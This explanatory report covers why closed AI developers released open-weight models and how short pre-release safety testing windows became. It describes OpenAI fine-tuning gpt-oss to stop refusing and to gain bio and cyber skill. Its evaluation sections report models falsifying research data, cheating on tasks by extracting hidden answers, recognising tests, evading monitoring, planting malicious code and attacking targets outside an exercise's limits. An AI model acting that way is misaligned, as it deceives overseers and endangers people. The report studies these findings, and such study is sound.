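A closed developer may give a model away to reach customers who can't or won't use one on someone else's servers. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) gives the examples of a financial company that wants to keep customer data on its own systems and a manufacturer that wants AI in factory machines with no internet connection. OpenAI couldn't sell either of them ChatGPT, so they would have turned to Llama or DeepSeek. With an open model of its own, OpenAI could serve these customers and also sell them its closed models for other work. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the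 research firm Forrester, told Goldman that OpenAI had been unable to offer a complete system to companies that needed part of it on their own machines.

A closed developer that releases an open-weight model risks losing customers who pay for its closed models. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks therefore expected OpenAI to publish a model large enough to interest programmers but not good enough to compete with what it sold. Taboga compares this strategy with the software industry's response to free software in the 1990s. Microsoft, for example, went from fighting the free operating system Linux to supporting it on its paid cloud service. A company can gain when related products become free if it controls something customers still have to pay for.

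### From "the wrong side of history" to gpt-oss

In the Reddit Q&A of 31 January 2025, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed "a different open source strategy", according to Fortune. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that this wasn't its highest priority.

Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised the model "in the coming months" and said startups and programmers had asked for models they could fine-tune, run on their own machines and use without giving up control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

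Altman then postponed the release twice. ActuIA reports that in June he attributed the delay to a technical advance that needed more time. He called it "unexpected and quite amazing" but never explained it, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. On 11 July he wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire it after release.

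OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after its planned July release. The models have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, respectively. The larger fits on a single data-centre chip and the smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any commercial use.

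The larger model did better than o3-mini on standard tests and came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI was still selling. OpenAI also let users see the models' full reasoning, which it had refused to do with o3-mini. It wanted outside developers to be able to check that reasoning for misbehaviour.

OpenAI made real concessions but kept its best products closed. It didn't publish the training data or the methods behind its most advanced models (Fortune, 2025), and it launched GPT-5 as a closed model the same month it released gpt-oss-120b. The open model was cheap to make by OpenAI's standards. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not counting research and staff.

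### Was gpt-oss an answer to R1?

Several people in the industry told Goldman that DeepSeek only partly explained OpenAI's planned open-weight model. Rao didn't see the model as a big reaction to DeepSeek's releases. He thought OpenAI recognised that value was moving from models to the systems around them, and wanted influence among programmers who used open models.

Meta was another likely target. It was about to release Llama 4, and Altman's announcement included a jibe at the Llama licence, which barred services with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model freely. A release aimed at Llama would still be a response to an open-weight rival, though not to R1.

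The timing is stronger evidence of R1's influence than it would be for an ordinary launch. OpenAI launches closed models every few months, but it had published no open language model for more than five years, even after Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. It reversed that policy within ten weeks of R1's release. Goldman also notes that one reason OpenAI had previously given for not publishing models was the risk that Chinese companies would use its technology. DeepSeek's success weakened that argument, because Chinese companies now had a strong reasoning model of their own.

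DeepSeek's R1 was probably the main reason OpenAI decided in early 2025 to release an open-weight model. Customers' demand for models they could run themselves might have led OpenAI to release one eventually, but if R1 brought the release forward by a year or more, it still counts as a response to an open rival.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to be dangerous

Most safety tests examine a model as the developer releases it, including its refusals. That is not enough for an open-weight model, because an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing or to become better at something harmful. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release the resulting models.

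They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The work had two stages:

- First, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
- Then they trained it further in each field. The biology version practised on specialist questions and learned to search the web more effectively. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions.

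Wallace and colleagues compared the results with two standards. The first was OpenAI's own "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, so o3 served as a reference point. The second standard was the open-weight models people could already download, including a newer version of R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

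In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average across these, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with web search.

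The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. The model still performed worse than o3, and neither could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker working privately might manage that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a monitored system.

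OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned models did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and said their results contributed to the decision to release the models.

The researchers may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, since they acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple. But they didn't fine-tune the other open models to be dangerous, so their comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models.

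A more basic problem with the comparison is also that new open rivals made gpt-oss easier to justify without making it any safer. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI found them good enough in biology that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. SecureBio had finished its tests by then, with R1 as the best open model in its comparison. If every developer justifies releases this way, small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

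### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated test.

OpenAI asked most reviewers to assess its fine-tuning work rather than repeat it. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment and expertise to fine-tune a model on this scale. Reviewers who did not repeat the work depended on what OpenAI showed them. METR (2025) received an early draft, a description of the training data and records from a trial run on o4-mini. It did not assess the whole model or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

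OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days, a tight limit for a release it could never recall. METR made 17 recommendations and counted eight as fully carried out and one as partly addressed. OpenAI ran only two of the six extra evaluations METR proposed.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI said it had fixed thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to the earlier draft. METR says it did so without changing its conclusions.

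### Did testing cause the July delay?

Altman's safety explanation for the delay is weaker evidence than an admission of haste would be, because companies benefit from saying that they delayed a product for safety. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid comparisons between its first open model in years and a stronger new rival, Kimi K2, which Moonshot published at about the time of the July postponement. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips presented the delay as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep up with Chinese open models.

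OpenAI had planned the worst-case study before the July delay. The paper's reference list shows that the researchers consulted a hacking competition's website on 16 May, and SecureBio completed its tests before Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI therefore did not need the delay for the whole study, but it did more work afterwards, including comparisons with Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Nobody seems to have reported another reason for the delay, so safety testing was probably at least part of the cause.

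Although gpt-oss was a response to open competition, OpenAI tested it more than usual and delayed its release by three weeks. OpenAI seems to have cared more about getting an irreversible release right than about releasing quickly. It also had less reason to hurry than with a flagship closed model, because it was giving gpt-oss away and lost little revenue by waiting.

### Google, Baidu and xAI

Other closed developers have published weights for different reasons, and some began before R1.

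| Model | Weights published | Probable relation to open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Google | From early 2024 | Not an answer to R1 or Llama 3.1; possibly to earlier open models |
| Grok-1, xAI | March 2024 | Probably more to do with Musk's dispute with OpenAI |
| Ernie 4.5, Baidu | June 2025 | Very probably an answer to DeepSeek |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI | August 2025 | Probably an answer to R1, and partly to Llama |
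| Grok 2.5, xAI | August 2025 | Unclear |
| Muse Glimmer, Meta | August 2026 | Aimed at Chinese open models, but probably in preparation before Kimi K3 |

Google's Gemma models are the clearest example of a closed developer also releasing open models, a strategy OpenAI later adopted. They draw on research from Google's closed Gemini models but are much smaller. Taboga lists Gemma and gpt-oss among the open models that American companies released after R1, and sees both as cases of established companies supplying open models themselves. Gemma fits that description, but R1 can't explain why Google adopted the strategy, since the first Gemma models came out about eleven months before R1.

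Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, its most permissive terms so far. Chinese developers had been offering strong models on similarly loose terms, so competition may explain Google's choice of licence better than its decision to release the model. The evidence for this is circumstantial.

Baidu changed its policy more abruptly, dropping its opposition to open models within 25 days of R1's release. It published the Ernie 4.5 family on 30 June 2025. By then it had stopped charging for its chatbot, so it had less to lose than OpenAI by giving its models away.

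xAI has mostly published models that it was about to replace or had already replaced. It released Grok-1 in March 2024, less than two weeks before announcing Grok-1.5, and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. An old model costs a company little to give away because most paying customers have moved on. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks before the Grok-1 release, accusing it of abandoning its commitment to openness. This explains the timing better than competition from open models does.

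### Why Anthropic hasn't published Claude

Anthropic has published no Claude weights, so competition from open-weight models doesn't force every closed developer to release weights in response. One plausible reason is that Anthropic fears copying, since it already tries to stop rivals from training on Claude's answers. Taboga recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusations remain disputed.

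But OpenAI had similar worries and still published gpt-oss. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation. The difference may lie partly in their businesses. Anthropic earns much of its money from difficult coding work, where a small open model would attract few extra customers. It also has safety reasons to keep the weights private. Because these reasons all favour the same decision, outsiders can't tell how much each one matters.

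### OpenAI chose price cuts in 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. It launched several closed models between 22 September and 4 November 2026, but its list of releases contains no open-weight model from that period. Earlier in the year, a user of its developer forum posted a detailed wish list for a new model in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. In August, the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its new chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

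Unlike R1, Kimi K3 doesn't seem to have prompted OpenAI to release an open-weight model. When cheap open models threatened its smaller products in July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. A lower price keeps customers on OpenAI's servers, where the company can still charge them and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The cut doesn't help customers who need to run a model themselves, who still have to choose between the ageing gpt-oss and other companies' models.

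Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was also openly hostile to open models by then. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes a post in which he warned of "full AI communism" if open models won out. His post was not company policy, but it differed sharply from Altman's remark 18 months earlier.

### Meta closes its best model, then promises to open it

Meta moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI. It was the best-known Western developer of open models until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights. This was its first new model since it reorganised its AI laboratories after accusations that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also describes Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI and its expensive hiring campaign. Meta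 now had much more money to recover and wanted models for its own products.

Meta said it might open future versions of Muse Spark, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promised to release those of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, considered a clear improvement on the restrictive Llama licences.

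Meta presented the release partly as a contest with China. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained about American restrictions that helped "foreign labs". *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) summarises a report that Meta was trying to win programmers back from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

K3 can't explain everything Meta announced. It had been on sale for only 25 days, which is very little time to train, test and publish a model like Glimmer, so Meta had probably started work on Glimmer before K3's release. The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 is more likely to have been a last-minute response to K3. According to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), Meta had launched that model with closed weights just five days earlier. If Meta had always intended to publish the weights, it could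 have said so at launch, as Moonshot did with K3, but it may have held the news back for a single large announcement.

Meta also had reasons to return to open models that didn't depend on K3. Patience sees the models mainly as a way to get Meta's AI onto computers and other devices that the company doesn't control. Zuckerberg's announcement also included a long letter with requests to the US government. Mozilla notes that Washington was debating a ban at the time and decided against it. An American company asking politicians to leave open models alone has a stronger case if it publishes good ones, and K3 probably made that argument more urgent.

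## How long models were tested before release

Outside testers had months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Since September 2024, published figures for outside testing have mostly ranged from three days to four weeks. It is hard to say exactly how much testing time has fallen because "testing time" can mean several things. Developers also rarely disclose how long their own staff spent testing a model.

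The testing window is the time between testers' first access to a model, or to a near-final checkpoint, and the model's public release. It is the longest testers could have worked before release, but they may have worked for much less time. The window also doesn't show how many people tested the model or what they tried.

### GPT-4o had one week of testing, or ten

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its own tests for the most serious dangers into about a week. The system card describes longer testing by outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. According to the card, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, they worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it.

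Both accounts can be right, because the week was for one set of internal tests and the ten weeks covered outsiders' work on a model that OpenAI was still training.

The length of testing also depends on which version of the model is counted. OpenAI invited outside safety testers for o3-mini on 20 December 2024, 42 days before release, but finalised the model only 14 days before. Tests on a December checkpoint would have shown much of what o3-mini could do, but could have missed faults that arose in the last weeks of training.

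Calendar days can also overstate how much testing was done. METR got access to o1-preview nine days before its release in September 2024 and finished testing after six. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives some of the testing time in hours. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours trying to break through the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which would take one person two and a half weeks or five people two and a half days. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours on the same task, which one person could do in two days.

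Published figures for testing time can differ even for the same models. The system card for o3 and o4-mini lists 15 days of outside testing, while METR's report gives three weeks. METR's figure may include time spent on preparation or analysis.

The value of testing time also depends on what testers can access. METR (2026) says the access OpenAI provided for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. "Railfree" appears to mean that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would make the model refuse. Testers with that access can learn more in a week than testers who see only finished answers, because they can check whether the model failed at a dangerous task or declined to do it.

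### "Just days"

A Financial Times investigation from April 2025 is the best-known evidence that testing became shorter. Eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, as staff or outsiders, told the newspaper they had been given "just days" for work that would normally take "several months", according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a news article about the investigation. Some had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

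*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the investigation, reports that the people who spoke to the newspaper also said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Testers often examined earlier checkpoints instead of the version that OpenAI released. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* also mentions gaps in tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

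Fine-tuning a model to be dangerous and then testing it takes much longer than asking the finished model questions, because someone has to collect specialist material and run the training first. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done little of this testing for its recent models, though it later did so with gpt-oss.

OpenAI accepted that testing had become shorter but disputed that it had become worse. It told the newspaper that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what safeguards it requires.

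The Financial Times story relied on eight anonymous sources, a large number for such a story, and they included both staff and outsiders. The many articles that followed all rely on that story and add no independent evidence. But OpenAI's own documents support part of its account. Six weeks before the story, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after giving METR seven days with an earlier checkpoint. This matches the complaints that testers had only days and were given old versions.

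Some testers had more time. METR spent between 15 days and three weeks testing o3, which OpenAI released less than a week after the investigation appeared. That is still far less than the six months for GPT-4, but the six months covers the whole process, while the "days" refer to how long individual testers had. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before the launch, but the model's system card doesn't say how long each of them had access, and some may have had only a few weeks.

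GPT-4 was also an unusual model to compare with. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, found in 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release, in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access to any model since. A week with GPT-4.5 was much less time than testers had with GPT-4, but more than METR apparently had with many models of that period.

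### Published testing times from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

The table shows how long outside testers had with each model. An empty cell means no duration seems to be public. Many of the figures come from a list that miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked. The list quotes system cards and METR's reports. CAISI is the US government's testing centre, and Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage.

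| Model | Public release | Time outside testers had | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months for the whole process | City AM |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About ten weeks before launch | miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR: 6 days | miclchen |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | At most 42 days, from the invitation to testers | OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR: 7 days | miclchen |
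| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | | miclchen (no entry) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | | miclchen (no entry) |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR: 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | | miclchen (no entry) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR: access for four weeks, work for three | METR; miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo: under a week | miclchen |
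| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute: 8 days; CAISI: one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute: 3 working days; CAISI: one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 (limited preview from 26 June) | | METR |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Two companies: about 100 hours and 16 hours | Anthropic |
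| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo: 3 days | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | | METR's list of evaluations |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | | |

The largest drop in testing time came between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview that September, although the GPT-4o figure covers a whole red-teaming programme and the o1-preview figure covers one evaluator. Testing time has since varied rather than declined steadily. Testers had about a week with GPT-4.5, about three weeks with o3 and GPT-5, and then about a week or less with most later models that have a published figure.

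GPT-5 had the longest testing period before release of any model since GPT-4o for which the start date is known. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before the release. That is also the minimum appropriate time for testing most of the gravest risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR needed only part of that time and sent OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August.

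The UK institute's time with Claude models was short even by these standards. Anthropic gave it Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before release and described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". The institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. It also tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, but the system card doesn't give the length of the testing.

The institute had no testing window before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had declined to let it test the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Some weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project during a test with internet access. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests. That may explain the decision, but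 Ticong found no stated reason for treating the two versions differently.

These figures are also a biased sample, because they cover only cases in which someone chose to publish a number. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to a dated list of its evaluations, including one of Opus 5.5 done in partnership with Anthropic and published on the day the model was released. METR must have had access before then, but the list doesn't show for how long.

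Dates can sometimes show the longest a model could have been tested, even when no duration is published. Opus 5's training data runs into May 2026 and Anthropic released the model on 24 July, so nobody can have tested the finished model for more than about 12 weeks. The actual time was probably much shorter, because Anthropic still had to finish training after collecting the data.

### Missing and late system cards

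If a developer publishes nothing about how it tested a model, outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests were. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish the safety documentation until about three weeks later. More recently, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro version.

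Google may have finished its tests in March and taken three weeks to write them up, so the late model card doesn't show that the tests were late. But customers were using the model during those weeks, and nobody outside Google could check the results or point out a missing test.

Late documentation dates back to at least 2024. The GPT-4o card describes red-teaming up to late June 2024, so OpenAI can't have finished the card until at least six weeks after the launch. METR's report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August, 12 weeks after the launch.

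A system card published on time can still need corrections. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which was much longer than most earlier cards, on the day it released the model. Six days later, it clarified which of the alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model can do well on tests that resemble its training. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the results of a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong settings.

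### Faster tests, smaller updates and more testers

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is at least partly right, because a developer can do the same amount of testing in less time if it automates more of the work, if the model differs little from one already tested, or if more people work at once.

Automation has made the largest difference. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took 200,000 chip-hours, counting only Astra's own computing. This would take 23 years on one chip but 20 hours on 10,000. Anthropic runs about 3,200 automated investigations of each new model, in which another model probes it for bad behaviour.

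Outside evaluators can use automation too. In August 2026, Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified the data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing a case. Apollo completed the 10,000 runs and another 20,000 for comparison within three days, which no team could have done by hand in six months.

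METR has also used AI to review test results. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

A small update to a tested model needs less testing than a new model. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 on its earlier work on GPT-5, and took two weeks instead of three. OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra card, 19 days after Astra's release. Developers that launch models often cannot avoid shortening some tests. A developer that launches a model every two weeks, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, would have to test 13 models at once to give each six months.

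Developers themselves decide what counts as a small update, and they can be wrong. Anthropic says it may skip slow studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous work, for models that don't push the limits of what AI can do. Opus 5 seems to fit this description, since Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5. Yet in one of the UK institute's simulated attacks on a computer network, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, which testers learned only by running the test. On average it still did worse there than Mythos 5, so Anthropic's overall judgement may well be right.

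More testers can also make up for fewer weeks. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, had more than 70 experts red-team GPT-5 over several weeks. Seventy people working full time for three weeks do about as much work as eight people in six months. The actual amount of work was probably lower, since many of the experts would have had other duties.

### Work that takes time however many people do it

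Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. A faster computer would not have helped much, because automated tests can only check for what someone has already thought of, and Apollo still had to work out what to test.

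Apollo ran into a similar problem with Astra. At the model's highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of cases that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, both because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use and because the testing window was short. Running the same scenario more times would not have shown whether Astra behaved differently in real use.

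Apollo would have needed more realistic scenarios, which take research to build. The UK institute had already done some of that research with Anthropic and others before it tested Opus 5. In one of the institute's evaluations, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of cases. The two models and sets of tests differ too much to compare directly, but the institute attributes most of the low figure to its new methods.

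Interpreting the results can be slow as well. METR tried to measure the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. It would probably need new tasks that are harder to cheat on, which people would have to design and check.

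Dangerous capabilities increasingly show up only in long tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance. Astra took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. A tester who had stopped after a day would have concluded that Astra couldn't do it. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't make a single 41-hour attempt finish sooner, and they need time to study one attempt before they design the next. A three-day window leaves time for one such attempt and perhaps part of a follow-up.

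Skilled red-teamers also learn as they test. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and got it to complete one of the forbidden tasks with specially written prompts, while 10a Labs found nothing in 16 hours. This is consistent with longer testing finding more, but the evidence is weak because the difference may be due to skill or luck.

### How long developers have to fix what testers find

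The time between the end of testing and the release may matter more than the length of the tests. If testers find a serious fault, the developer has to fix it and then test again to check that the fix worked and caused no new problems. Published dates show the length of this interval for five models.

| Model | Outside testers finished or gave first results | Release | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
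| o1-preview | METR, 9 September 2024 | 12 September | 3 |
| GPT-5 | METR, 1 August 2025 | 7 August | 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, 14 November 2025 | 19 November | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, about 20 November 2025 | 24 November | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, 9 April 2026 | 23 April | 14 |

In less than a week, a developer can adjust the filters around a model or restrict who can use it, but probably can't retrain the model and repeat the main tests. So in most of these cases, the developer could have responded to a serious problem in the model itself only by postponing the launch. The dates don't show whether testers had already passed on warnings informally.

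People who spoke to the Financial Times complained about testing on earlier checkpoints, but starting with them could let testers report sooner. Early tests leave more time for repairs than tests on the final version, but their results may not apply to the released model, so good testing needs both. In 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, and Ticong reports that the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

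### Astra's delay

A developer can take more time over its own tests while outsiders still get very little time for theirs, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

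OpenAI released Astra, a flagship product, 27 days later. By then it had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test the model's protections. OpenAI doesn't seem to have given an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

The outside evaluators had much less time. Apollo had a near-final version for three days, but had fast access with Astra's reasoning visible for only two of them. The UK institute also had limited time, according to the card. It found signs that Astra could evade monitoring, but couldn't finish the tests that would have shown how this worked when Astra acted as an agent. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still investigating why Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the limits of a simulated exercise.

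Four private red-teaming companies also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The card doesn't say how long they had to test.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of customers on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. It limited the first release at the US government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare.

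The testing window for GPT-5.6 is 13 days longer if it is counted to general access instead of to the preview. But METR published its evaluation on the day the preview began, so it can't have used those extra days. Early customers could notice faults during the preview, and OpenAI could watch how they used the model before releasing it more widely. That is useful, but customers mostly use a model for their own work and don't search it systematically for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had done something similar on its own initiative two months earlier, when it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

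## Whether open competition shortened testing

Outside testers have mostly had less time with new models since the middle of 2024, and strong open models came out over the same years. The argument that the open models were a cause rests on four premises:

1. Open releases cost closed developers business or standing.
2. That pressure made closed developers launch models earlier than they otherwise would have.
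3. They saved the time on safety testing and not on something else, such as training, product work or marketing.
4. The tests they skipped or cut short would have caught problems that reached the public.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, open competition shortened testing, and if premise 4 is also true, the shorter testing did harm. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

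### Did open models cost closed developers business?

A leading model starts to lose revenue share soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 versions that ranked in the top tenth when they appeared on OpenRouter. The median version lost half its share within twelve weeks, counting from about a month after launch, and 96% within a year.

To work out who gained market share, the researchers used older models as a baseline. A model at least 26 weeks old whose price hasn't changed should be as attractive as before, so if such models lose share, the alternatives must have improved. By this method, newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the share a leading version lost. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

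Zhang and colleagues didn't divide these rivals into open and closed, but their demand model gives a rough idea of how much open models matter. If one closed developer stopped improving while everyone else carried on, it would lose about 87% of its share in a year. If all closed developers stopped, each would still lose about 41% to open alternatives. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the best open model closed about half of its capability gap with the frontier, and the researchers calculate that a narrowing of that size raises the 41% to about 66%. These figures are shaky because the "open alternative" in the data is a mixture of free services, little-used models and models without test scores, while well-known open models such as DeepSeek's count as ordinary rivals.

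Taboga puts the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI at 64% in the week DeepSeek released R1 and 62% a year later. By the week of 20 July 2026, it had fallen to 23%. The four companies' traffic still grew over the whole period, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week.

Nearly all of the fall in these companies' share came in the first half of 2026, so R1 and the other open models of 2025 hardly reduced that share. Kimi K3 can't explain much of the fall either, because Moonshot had been selling it for only four days when that last week began.

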